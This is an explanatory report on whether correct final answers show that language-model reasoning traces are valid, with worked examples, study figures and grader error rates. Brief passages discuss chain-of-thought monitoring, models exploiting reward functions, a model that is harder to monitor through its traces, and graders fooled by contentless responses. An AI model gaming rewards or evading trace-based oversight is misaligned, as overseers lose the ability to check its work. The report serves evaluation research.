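# Verifying reasoning in language models when only final answers can be checked

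## What a reasoning trace is and what a final answer can show about it

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, each new piece depending on the text before it. On a problem with several steps, the model usually writes out some working before it gives an answer. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace, or trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. It looks like reasoning in the ordinary sense, which Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another. It is harder to tell whether a trace is reasoning in that sense, because somebody has to read the argument and judge it.

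Judging the final answer is much easier. The people who set the problem supply a reference answer, which they consider correct, and a program compares the model's answer with it. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model puts its answer in a marked box, and the program extracts the contents and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the check runs the model's code against test cases. Neither kind of check examines the trace.

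### One problem and four responses

In a short word problem, a baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and then sells 9 rolls. How many rolls remain? The reference answer is 15.

| Response | Trace | Final answer | State of the trace | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 trays of 6 rolls make 4 × 6 = 24. After the sale, 24 − 9 = 15 remain. | 15 | valid | 1 |
| B | A tray holds 6 rolls and the baker sells 9, so 6 + 9 = 15 remain. | 15 | flawed | 1 |
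| C | 4 trays of 6 rolls make 4 × 6 = 24. After the sale, 24 − 9 = 14 remain. | 14 | valid until a slip at the end | 0 |
| D | 4 trays of 6 rolls make 4 + 6 = 10. After the sale, 10 + 9 = 19 remain. | 19 | wrong throughout | 0 |

A trace is valid if its steps follow from the problem and earlier steps and lead to the stated answer. Only response A has a valid trace. Response B is a false positive, meaning that its final answer is correct but its trace is flawed. Its arithmetic is right, but it never uses the number of trays, and its answer is correct only because 6 + 9 happens to equal 24 − 9.

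The answer check separates four of the six possible pairs of responses (A from C, A from D, B from C, B from D). It gives A and B the same mark, although A derives the answer and B reaches it by coincidence. It also gives C and D the same mark, though C contains one bad subtraction and D misunderstands the whole problem. It marks B above C, even though B's reasoning is worse.

Real models produce responses like B. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes one to a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model's trace gets 6 masks a day, then states that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by 2 and gets 12, the right answer. The researchers chose this example because it was bad, and how common such cases are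 depends heavily on the problems and the model.

If a problem has only one correct answer, a valid trace must reach it, so a wrong final answer shows that there was an error in the trace or between the trace and the answer. A correct answer doesn't show that the trace is valid. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 such problems right, and every final answer matches the conclusion of its trace. At most 80 of the traces are valid, and judging from the answers alone, they could all be invalid.

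Checking a final answer also depends on the reference answer being correct. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers. A valid trace fails the check on these questions because its answer doesn't match the reference.

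It also depends on how a study tests validity. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, work with computer-generated school mathematics, where a program knows which quantities each step ought to use. Their checker verifies four things:

- every quantity that a step uses has an earlier definition;
- each step draws on the right inputs;
- the arithmetic holds;
- the trace ends at the quantity the question asks for.

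This kind of checker would reject response B for using the wrong inputs. It would pass response D, which uses the right numbers in each step and adds them correctly, because the checker does not examine which operation combines two quantities. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which explains how a "valid" trace in their study can come with a wrong answer. Yeadon and colleagues instead ask physicists to find the earliest step that makes a false claim, and they do not count a plausible claim as an error just because it lacks a proof. A figure for "valid traces" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

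### Valid, faithful and sufficient

Validity concerns the written argument. People often confuse it with whether the model used the trace, or with whether a reader could reach the answer from the trace alone.

A faithful trace reflects what led the model to its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from validity because a trace may report exactly what the model relied on and still be wrong. A sufficient trace contains enough information to determine the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) expresses sufficiency as a low H(A | C), the uncertainty that remains about the answer A given the trace C. The paper stresses that sufficiency shows only that the information is present. Whether the model relied on that information is a causal question, which cannot be answered from a transcript.

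The rolls problem can show each property failing while the other two hold.

If the model that wrote response B actually got 15 by adding 6 and 9, its trace is faithful. A reader can also get 15 from the trace alone, but the trace is not valid.

Now suppose the prompt contains a stray note giving the answer as 15. The model copies the number and writes out response A's working. Every step is correct and the steps lead to 15, but they played no part in producing the answer. If the note had given 17, the model would have answered 17. Jia and colleagues describe this pattern with a misleading hint. The model's answer changes to match the hint, while the trace stays nearly the same and never mentions it.

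Sufficiency fails if the trace reads "4 × 6 = 24 rolls. Now take away the rolls that the baker sold", followed by the answer 15. Both statements fit the problem, and the model may well have relied on both, but a reader who has only the trace does not know that the baker sold 9.

That conclusion changes if the reader also has the question. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score coverage, which is whether the person who set the task could follow the trace to the model's output without adding any non-trivial reasoning. The missing 9 hardly matters by that standard, since the user can look it up and subtract. Coverage is more practical for supervising a model and the stricter standard is easier to turn into a formula, but neither measures whether the model used the trace.

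Researchers use "faithfulness" inconsistently. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that it most commonly means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to validity. Jia and colleagues make sufficiency one of three requirements for a faithful trace. This report uses "faithful" only to describe how well a trace matches the way the model actually reached its answer.

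An answer check cannot detect an unfaithful reasoning trace. Response A earns a 1 whether the model worked out the sum or copied it from a note. Finding out which it did requires an intervention, such as altering a step and observing whether the answer changes.

### The same reasoning in other words

Response A's trace could also have read "Each tray holds 6 rolls and there are 4 trays, which gives 24. Selling 9 leaves 15." or "Let r be the number of rolls that remain. Then r = 4 × 6 − 9 = 24 − 9 = 15." The wording differs each time, but the semantic content, meaning the claims, the values and the dependencies between them, is the same. In every version, 24 comes from 4 and 6, and 15 comes from 24 and 9.

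Anyone who wants to count how many different lines of reasoning a model produces has to decide how much detail to keep when grouping traces as "the same". That decision sets the level of abstraction, and it changes which traces fall together:

- By exact words, response A and its two rewrites are three different traces.
- By claims, they are one trace. Response C stays outside because it contains a false claim, 24 − 9 = 14.
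- By dependency graph, a record of which quantities feed into which, C joins them. So does D, which also combines 4 with 6 and then brings in the 9.
- By plan (find how many rolls the baker made, then allow for the sale), a trace that reaches 24 by adding 6 four times joins as well, although its graph has extra steps.
- By final answer only, B comes in, and C and D drop out.

Grouping by final answer puts together some traces that share no reasoning and separates others that share nearly all of it, so it is not just a coarser version of the other groupings.

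*RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) moves traces between such levels by having a model compress each one into a structured outline, then into its key decisions, then into a single core insight. Rewording a trace at a fixed level is less drastic but can still alter the reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) paraphrased traces and used another model, GPT-5.1, to check whether each paraphrase contained reasoning equivalent to the original's. In samples of 100 each, 98% of science traces, 93% of mathematics traces and 92% of logic traces passed. In mathematics and logic, the paraphrase sometimes lost a nuance of an intricate argument.

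### Why people check answers

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on whether the final answer is correct, while process supervision gives feedback on individual reasoning steps. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes the same distinction. On the rolls problem, process supervision would mark both steps of response A right, the single step of B wrong, the first step of C right and its second wrong, and both steps of D wrong. These marks distinguish every pair of responses that can't be told apart by checking the answer alone.

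To score the steps of reasoning traces at scale, developers train a process reward model (PRM). The training labels can come from people who judge each step or from rollouts, which are sampled continuations from a given point to a final answer. A step gets a good label if many rollouts from it end correctly. In their survey, Lee and Hockenmaier say that people's judgements concern a step's validity, while rollouts measure what they call utility, the step's contribution to getting the right answer.

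Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which an automatic check, usually of the final answer, sets the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term, with a reward function that gives a fixed reward α if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. The best-known example is DeepSeek's model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its developers sampled 16 responses per question and gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the working between designated markers. Nothing else about the working affected the reward. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks, including ones that score steps, because it had found that models in large-scale training learn to exploit them.

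The main reason for preferring final answers is that they take less work to label. Uesato and colleagues estimated that a final-answer label takes 1 to 4 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, while a written solution takes hundreds. Labeling steps also requires people who understand the subject. In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had the resources to get physicist labels for only 174 of their 237 traces.

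The other reason is that people disagree about steps. In a pilot for the same study, six annotators independently scored 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the trace contained an error. They named the same step as the first error only 43% of the time, or 64% if a neighbouring step counted as a match. The biggest source of disagreement was exploration, where a model tries an approach and then drops it. Yeadon and colleagues decided not to count a false start as an error unless the model makes a false claim along the way.

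Such disagreement between raters can obscure how often right answers have flawed traces. For one model that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers alone, 7.9% of right answers counted as having a flawed trace if both raters had to find an error, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. Those raters could also see the reference solution. An answer-blind check, in which the judge does not see the reference answer, is harder because the judge does not know where the argument should end.

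### Who relies on the inference from answer to reasoning

Benchmark makers who present a score as a measure of reasoning assume that correct answers reflect reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues point out that model announcements compare systems on "reasoning" tests such as GPQA and AIME by the share of correct answers. Some of those answers may come from memory or from a shortcut in the question, and the score does not separate them from answers the model worked out.

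Developers who train with RLVR rely on it less openly. They only need rewarding correct answers to improve the model's answers, and it does. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a 2024 competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Puduppully and colleagues object to the further step of treating the resulting traces as derivations of those answers. The reward favours any trace that helps the model reach the right answer, even if the reasoning in it is invalid.

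Overseers read traces to find out what a model is doing and why. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that models that exploit flaws in their reward functions or are misled by malicious instructions often write this openly in their traces. For this purpose, faithfulness matters more than validity, because overseers want the trace to reveal a bad plan if the model has one. Emmons and colleagues also rely on final answers. They score only responses with correct answers to difficult tasks, because they take success to imply that the necessary reasoning took place. This inference is sensible for hard tasks that a model cannot do without written working, but weaker when the model can guess, recall or compute the answer internally.

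Overseers outside the company that developed the model may not have the trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish the raw trace from a provider's summary of it and from the explanation that a user reads. A summary can drop the hedging and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI's reasoning models expose only summaries, while Anthropic offered a mode that returns the raw text. Judging a summary to be valid does not by itself establish that the trace behind it is valid.

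The newest models also seem to depend less on their traces to reach an answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) records OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor through its traces than earlier models and can complete many more tasks without a trace. When a model can solve a task without a trace, a correct answer is weaker evidence that the trace it wrote produced that answer.

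## How often a correct answer comes with flawed reasoning

How much a correct answer should raise anyone's confidence in the trace depends on three numbers. Let s be the share of a model's traces that are valid, a the share of valid traces whose final answers pass the check, and g the share of flawed traces whose final answers pass anyway. Out of all responses, a fraction sa is valid and correct, and a fraction (1 − s)g is flawed and correct. No other response passes, so the share of correct answers that have valid traces is

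P(valid | correct) = sa / (sa + (1 − s)g).

On a problem with only one correct answer, *a* should be 1. In practice it is slightly lower, because some reference answers are wrong, some answers are misread, and tests of validity miss some errors.

Suppose a model writes valid traces for 60% of a set of problems, and 95% of the valid traces and 10% of the flawed ones reach the correct answer. In 1,000 responses, 570 of the 600 valid traces and 40 of the 400 flawed ones reach the correct answer, so 93% of the correct answers (570 of 610) have valid traces. On a harder set, the model writes valid traces only 10% of the time, 90% of those reach the correct answer, and 10% of the flawed traces still do. Now 90 valid traces and 90 flawed ones reach the correct answer, so only half of the correct answers have valid traces.

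The check itself barely changed, since a valid trace was 9.5 times as likely to pass as a flawed one on the first set and 9 times as likely on the second. But the second set has far more flawed traces, so more of them pass. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of valid reasoning on harder problems, unless g falls along with s. If only 1% of flawed traces passed on the harder set, 91% of correct answers would have valid traces. If the questions were multiple choice with four options, blind guessing would put g at about 25%, and that share would drop to 29%.

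The score alone is not enough to determine s, a and g. A model that never wrote a valid trace would also score 61%, the same as the first model, if 61% of its flawed traces passed the final-answer check.

### Problems where a program can check every step

Puduppully and colleagues made the most exact measurement, using a problem generator called iGSM. Each problem lists relations between quantities in random order, and the task is to find one quantity. In one example, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has, keeping only the remainder after division by 23 at each step. A salt marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18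 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and each marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14.

The program checks four things in a trace: definitions, inputs, arithmetic and final quantity. It checks inputs by name, not by value. Suppose a trace added the number of manatees to the ilea where it should have added the salivary glands. It would fail the input check even though it still computed 21 + 18 and ended at 14.

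Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with 124 million parameters each, on problems of up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and minimal, meaning that it computed nothing the question did not need. They then tested the main model on 4,096 new problems at each of several difficulties, including some beyond anything in training. Their counts are enough to work out s, a and g:

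| Operations | Valid traces (s) | Valid traces with correct answers (a) | Invalid traces with correct answers (g) | Correct answers with valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 41% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 80.2% | 96.0% | 32% | 92.5% |
| 21 | 70.9% | 96.0% | 33% | 87.5% |
| 22 | 56.7% | 93.9% | 34% | 78.6% |
| 23 | 42.4% | 93.7% | 32% | 68.4% |

Within the training range, a correct answer almost always came with a valid trace. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid traces. Nearly all of the decline comes from s. The model wrote fewer valid traces as the problems grew, while an invalid trace kept roughly a one in three chance of a correct answer. (The 41% at 15 operations rests on only 49 invalid traces.)

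One in three is much higher than chance would produce. A uniform random guess among 23 values is right about 4% of the time. If g were that low, 94% of the correct answers on the hardest problems would have had valid traces. The answers were still correct because most of the errors didn't change any number the answers depended on.

On the hardest problems, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 366 of these, the fault could be found from the trace alone. Nearly all of the 366 failed to parse, in one case because a step used a capital U when the trace had defined only a lower-case u. None contained an arithmetic error. The other 384 passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem's dependencies. A reader would have had to check the steps against the problem to find the fault.

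When the researchers repeated the training, the model answered only 47.3% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% in the first run, but 68% of the correct answers again had valid traces. Training for twice as long raised this share to 71%.

### Training on swapped, scrambled and wasteful traces

Puduppully and colleagues also changed the traces used to train the models. In the most drastic version, they paired each problem and its correct answer with a trace from an unrelated problem. This model never wrote a valid trace, yet it answered 82% of problems in the training range correctly. When it was asked about the bones of a shark, it wrote a few lines about canned peas and canned broth and then gave the right answer, 11.

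The 82% overstates the model's ability because most of those problems are short. The model solved almost all problems with up to four operations but only 20% of those with fifteen. On longer problems it scored about 17%, close to the 15% it would get by always answering 0. A model trained to answer with no trace did slightly better within the training range, at 88%, so the swapped traces seem to have contributed nothing.

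Scrambled traces did help the model reach correct answers. The researchers shuffled together the tokens in the opening sentences of each training trace. At the mildest setting, which scrambled about a fifth of the tokens, the model matched the one trained on clean traces at every difficulty, although none of its traces passed the checker. At the next setting, it still got 75% of fifteen-operation problems right, against 25% for the model with no trace. One of its responses begins with a few lines of gibberish, followed by readable steps that use two values from the gibberish, 13 and 22. Both values and the final answer are correct. Evidently, a trace can help a model compute an answer even if nobody could follow it as a derivation.

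The remaining experiments examine whether models avoid unnecessary computation. Tian Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, noticed that their models computed only the quantities a question needed, and took this as evidence of planning. But the traces used to train those models also contained only the needed quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces on fifteen-operation problems left out all the unneeded quantities, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

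The researchers also kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. In training, the question always concerns the quantity at the end of the chain, so a model that simply works towards the end will appear to choose the steps it needs. Among correctly answered problems with 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of traces with unneeded quantities from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more spare relations, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the unneeded steps belonged to the chain for the original question. These traces are still valid, since each unneeded step is true, and over 90% of the traces for the changed questions had no unneeded steps. The result weakens the case for planning but does not refute it.

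Puduppully and colleagues draw narrow conclusions. Their models are small and their problems artificial, so the 31.6% figure does not carry over to the most capable models. They did not measure faithfulness, and a model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally. But they do establish that the share of valid traces can drop on unfamiliar problems even when every training trace was valid and nothing in training rewarded concealment.

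### Hand-checked answers from larger models

People have to check the reasoning of larger models on ordinary problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards, to 146 competition problems that ask for a final answer. Graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, and each judgement went through three rounds of review. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it, so a gap in the argument was enough to fail it.

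The models got 117 answers right, and 58 of these, or 49.6%, had sound reasoning. The share varied by source:

| Source | Problems | Correct answers | Correct with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |

In the formula's terms, a is 1 because all 58 sound solutions had correct answers. Of the 88 flawed solutions, 59 also had correct answers, so g is 67%. Luck can't plausibly explain a rate this high. Many competition problems ask for a largest value or for all solutions, and a solver can often find the answer without proving that nothing else works. A strict standard counts solutions without that proof as flawed, which lowers s and raises g.

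The 49.6% calls for caution for two reasons. The annotators had the official solutions, so they knew the correct answers when they judged the reasoning. The solutions they graded also averaged only about five steps, which suggests that they saw a tidy write-up rather than the much longer working that these models produce first.

In more recent models, flawed reasoning behind correct answers also becomes more common as problems get harder. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers in which a shortcut replaces the reasoning that the problem is meant to test. They found this in 2.2% of cases on common mathematics problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Shortcuts accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model. Excluding them can change how models rank. GPT-5.5 scored 48.1% and Kimi K3 scored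 46.9%, but with shortcuts excluded, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and Kimi K3 scored 41.7%.

Those rates come from an automatic, answer-blind judge, which Ren and colleagues tested against expert labels on 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The judge flagged 32.4% of the solutions and the experts flagged 35.2%, but the judge caught only 61% of the solutions that the experts flagged. About a third of its flags must therefore have been on solutions that the experts had passed. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the judge both misses shortcuts and reports some that experts don't see, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

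### Why drawing more samples can raise the false-positive share

Developers often generate many responses to a problem and keep one that has the right answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra attempts give valid reasoning more chances to appear. They used general-purpose Llama models and Qwen2.5-Math models, which specialise in mathematics, and generated up to 256 responses per problem. The test set had 90 problems from AIME, an American competition, and samples of 100 each from an easier and a harder collection.

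Human annotators counted a correct answer as a false positive if the response skipped essential steps or contained a logical, conceptual or calculation error. They could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. The paper's text compares the false-positive rates without giving percentages. Accuracy measured by hand stayed below accuracy measured automatically, no matter how many responses the researchers sampled. For the largest Qwen model, the false-positive rate rose with the difficulty of the problems. On AIME, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher rate than a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

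The false-positive rate also depended on how successes were counted. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of N responses has the right answer. Best-of-N counts it as solved only if the response that a reward model scores highest has the right answer. Pass@N scored much higher under automatic marking, but it also had a much higher false-positive rate, and its lead shrank when people checked the reasoning.

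Sampling more responses to a single problem does not change the expected share of flawed traces among the correct ones. Sixteen times as many responses will contain, on average, sixteen times as many correct answers with sound reasoning and sixteen times as many with flawed reasoning. However, more samples can produce correct responses to problems that previously had none.

Suppose a model attempts 100 easier problems like the first set above, where 61% of responses reach the right answer and 4% of responses do so with flawed reasoning. It also attempts 100 harder problems that it cannot solve, where 2% of its responses reach the right answer anyway. If we keep the first correct response to each problem, one attempt per problem yields about 63 correct responses, of which 6 (10%) are flawed. With 16 attempts, every easier problem yields a correct response, but so do about 28 of the harder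 ones, and the flawed share rises to 27%. With 256 attempts, nearly all the harder problems yield a correct response, and the flawed share reaches 53%.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. They use the formula above with a set to 1 and consider a problem whose first correct answer comes on the Nth attempt. The observed pass rate is then 1/N, and the best single estimate of s is (1/N − g)/(1 − g), or 0 if that is negative. With g at 10%, the estimated chance that the correct answer is a false positive is 11% when N is 2, 33% when N is 4 and 78% when N is 8. From N = 10 onwards, it is 100%, because flawed traces alone would explain a pass rate that low. Their proof uses a uniform prior over s instead of this rough estimate, and shows that the expected false-positive share rises strictly with N.

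The proof assumes that g is the same for every problem, which Rao and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. So they also had human experts re-examine responses that an automatic verifier had passed. Among problems that needed two attempts to produce both a passing and a failing response, 28% of the passing responses were false positives, compared with 35% for problems that needed three or four attempts and 49% for those that needed five to eight. The rate rises as in the worked example with g at 10%, but less steeply.

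When a developer trains on these responses, the problems that a model answers correctly only after many attempts are the most likely to contribute flawed reasoning.

### How flawed reasoning reaches the right answer

One flaw is guessing, where the model picks a plausible answer or a convenient assumption and carries on as if it had justified it. In one of Guo and colleagues' cases, the problem gives two inequalities about an unknown function and asks for f(2016)/2016. The model assumes without argument that the function is quadratic, fits the coefficients and gets 504, which is right. Sometimes the model guesses openly. Ren and colleagues quote one that wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before it proposed a candidate. When they used an instruction that discouraged shortcuts and allowed the model to abstain, the share of correct answers on hard mathematics problems fell from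 50.6% to 37.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%.

Some traces rely on **unproved patterns**, where the model tests a few cases and generalises. One problem in Guo and colleagues' collection asks for all non-negative integers m and n with (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) = m². The model tries n from 0 to 6, finds that only n = 0 works and checks a few common factors. It then correctly concludes that there are no other solutions, but nothing in its trace rules out larger values of n.

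A model can make a mistake and still reach the correct answer if a second mistake cancels it or if the structure of the problem keeps it from affecting the answer. In one iGSM trace, the model computed a quantity as 15 instead of 6, but the answer depended only on the difference between that quantity and another defined as 5 more than it, which is 5 either way. Multiplying by zero or taking an absolute value can also remove an error. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a trace that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question asks for |x|.

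A model can reach a correct answer by recalling the answer or a key formula from memory and, at most, checking that it fits. Ren and colleagues found this especially in the sciences. In physics, 66% of the shortcuts involved a formula the model had assumed rather than derived, and in chemistry, 60% involved a candidate answer the model had proposed and then checked for consistency.

It is hard to tell from the text of a response whether a model recalled the answer or guessed it. In one AIME response that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a Llama model describes seven steps of a solution ("derive a formula", "simplify") without carrying out any of them, then gives the correct answer, 245. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and it seems more likely that the model remembered the answer or did calculations it didn't write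 down. But 256 blind guesses would have about a 23% chance of including the right answer, so luck is a serious possibility if someone picks out the one correct response from a large batch.

How to lower g depends on this distinction. Asking for an answer from a larger range makes guessing less successful but does little when the model remembers the answer. Changing the numbers in the problem makes a remembered answer useless, but some mistakes may still lead to the correct answer because of how the problem is structured.

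### What counts as a flaw

One of Guo and colleagues' examples shows how much depends on the definition of flawed reasoning. An intelligence station has four passwords and each week picks one at random from the three it did not use the week before. The task is to find the probability that it uses password A in week 7, given that it uses A in week 1. The trace sets up the right recurrence, P(n + 1) = (1 − P(n))/3, works through it week by week without a mistake, and gets 61/243. It then adds a second derivation as a check, which has a wrong sign in the general formula and loses a minus sign when substituting n = 7, but also ends with 61/243.

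Guo and colleagues classify this trace as a correct answer from a flawed derivation. Its second derivation does contain two errors, but the trace had already established the answer before that derivation began. The trace is therefore a false positive if every false statement counts, but not if only errors that the answer depends on count.

The iGSM results show what this can do to a rate. Each row below applies a different standard to the same 2,376 correct answers on the hardest problems:

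| What counts as a flaw | Traces | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The trace fails any check | 750 | 31.6% |
| The trace looks sound by itself but conflicts with the problem | 384 | 16.2% |
| A step in such a trace uses the wrong inputs and gets a wrong number | 143 | 6.0% |
| The wrong number feeds into the answer, where its effect cancels | 20 | 0.8% |

The program could not sort the traces that failed to parse, so some of them may contain worse errors than a misnamed symbol. Even so, the figure can range from under 1% to almost a third for the same model, problems and traces.

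Which of these standards is right depends on what the reader wants to know. In most of the 384 traces in the second row, the flawed step used a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value. This mistake makes no number in the trace wrong, but the model would have been wrong if the values had differed. A reader should count such traces as flawed when judging whether the method would work on the next problem, but need not when judging only whether the numbers can be trusted.

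Studies also disagree about whether a missing justification counts as a flaw. Guo and colleagues fail a solution for an unjustified step even if the step is true. Yeadon and colleagues excuse missing proofs, and they found flawed traces behind 24 of 154 correct physics answers (16%). A trace that correctly tests a few cases and then states the true general result without proof would fail in the first study and pass in the second. The studies also used different problems and models, so the difference between 50% and 16% does not measure progress.

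Under Ren and colleagues' definition, even a valid argument can count as flawed. One of their examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, searched the primes nearby, and found six whose product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model used a numerical search instead of number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves the answer, even though the trace is poor evidence that the model knows the intended theory.

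## Making the final answer a stronger check

Someone who can check only final answers can still lower g, the chance that a flawed trace passes. That chance depends on both the problem and the grader, which is the program or model that compares an answer with the reference answer.

### When two answers are the same

A model can write one half as 1/2, 0.5 or "a half". A grader has to find the answer in the response, strip out the formatting and decide whether what remains equals the reference. It can do the last step in several ways:

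- String matching compares the two texts. It rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, unless somebody has written a rule for that case.
- Symbolic equivalence uses algebra software to test whether two expressions have the same value. It handles 0.5 and 1/2 but usually can't read "a half".
- A model grader reads both answers and judges whether they mean the same thing. It copes with words and units, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

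Rule-based graders, which use string matching, symbolic equivalence or both, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the PHYBench benchmark. The grader gave a model no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same fraction with its top and bottom multiplied by √6.

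Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often graders reject correct answers, without needing anyone to judge the answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection had to be a mistake. Each grader was tested only on the kinds of rewriting it was built to handle. A string matcher accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and a grader based on symbolic equivalence accepted 87.3%. Math-Verify, a widely used library, accepted 79.9% in its default setting and 53.8% in another. In the default setting, 93% of its errors came from spaces and punctuation, and a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection.

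The symbolic grader never rejected a correct rewrite, but it crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of them. It also accepted some wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller.

Models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so Xin's figures are not error rates for ordinary use. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based graders on real responses to mathematics problems. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. The graders did worse on responses from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

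*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, but it is the share of rejections that are mistaken, which depends on how often the model is right. Of 226,000 responses that a rule-based grader had rejected, 38.5% were correct. The grader most often rejected these because the answer or the reference contained words. If a grader rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, 12% of its rejections are mistakes when the model is right half the time, and 56% are mistakes when it is right 90% of the time.

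Rule-based graders do worst outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested two graders on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based grader accepted 22.2% of them, while a model trained for grading accepted 78.7%.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that model graders, unlike rule-based ones, tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In one comparison on competition mathematics, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Another model grader was an exception, accepting only 2% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Some model graders also accept responses with no content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, and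 GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

Specialised graders do better. The smallest version of *xVerify* (2025), with half a billion parameters, beat every grader in its developers' comparison except GPT-4o. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) found that miscalculation was the most common cause of grading errors, so they gave a small model a Python interpreter and a unit converter. This model correctly judged 91.9% of a hard set of answers, compared with 88.7% for OpenAI's much larger o3.

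Rule-based graders are nearly always right when they accept an answer, so it makes sense to apply the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a model. Huang and colleagues found that this raised the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, while over 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

### What grading errors do to the score

Of the 1,000 responses to the harder set of problems discussed earlier, 180 have correct answers, and half of those have valid traces. The table shows how different graders would judge the same responses.

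| Grading | Answers accepted | Accepted answers with valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 180 | 50% |
| Rejects 14% of correct answers | 155 | 50% |
| Rejects 10% of correct answers, accepts 30% of wrong ones | 408 | 21% |
| One reference in ten is wrong and matches a mistake that half the flawed traces make | 207 | 39% |

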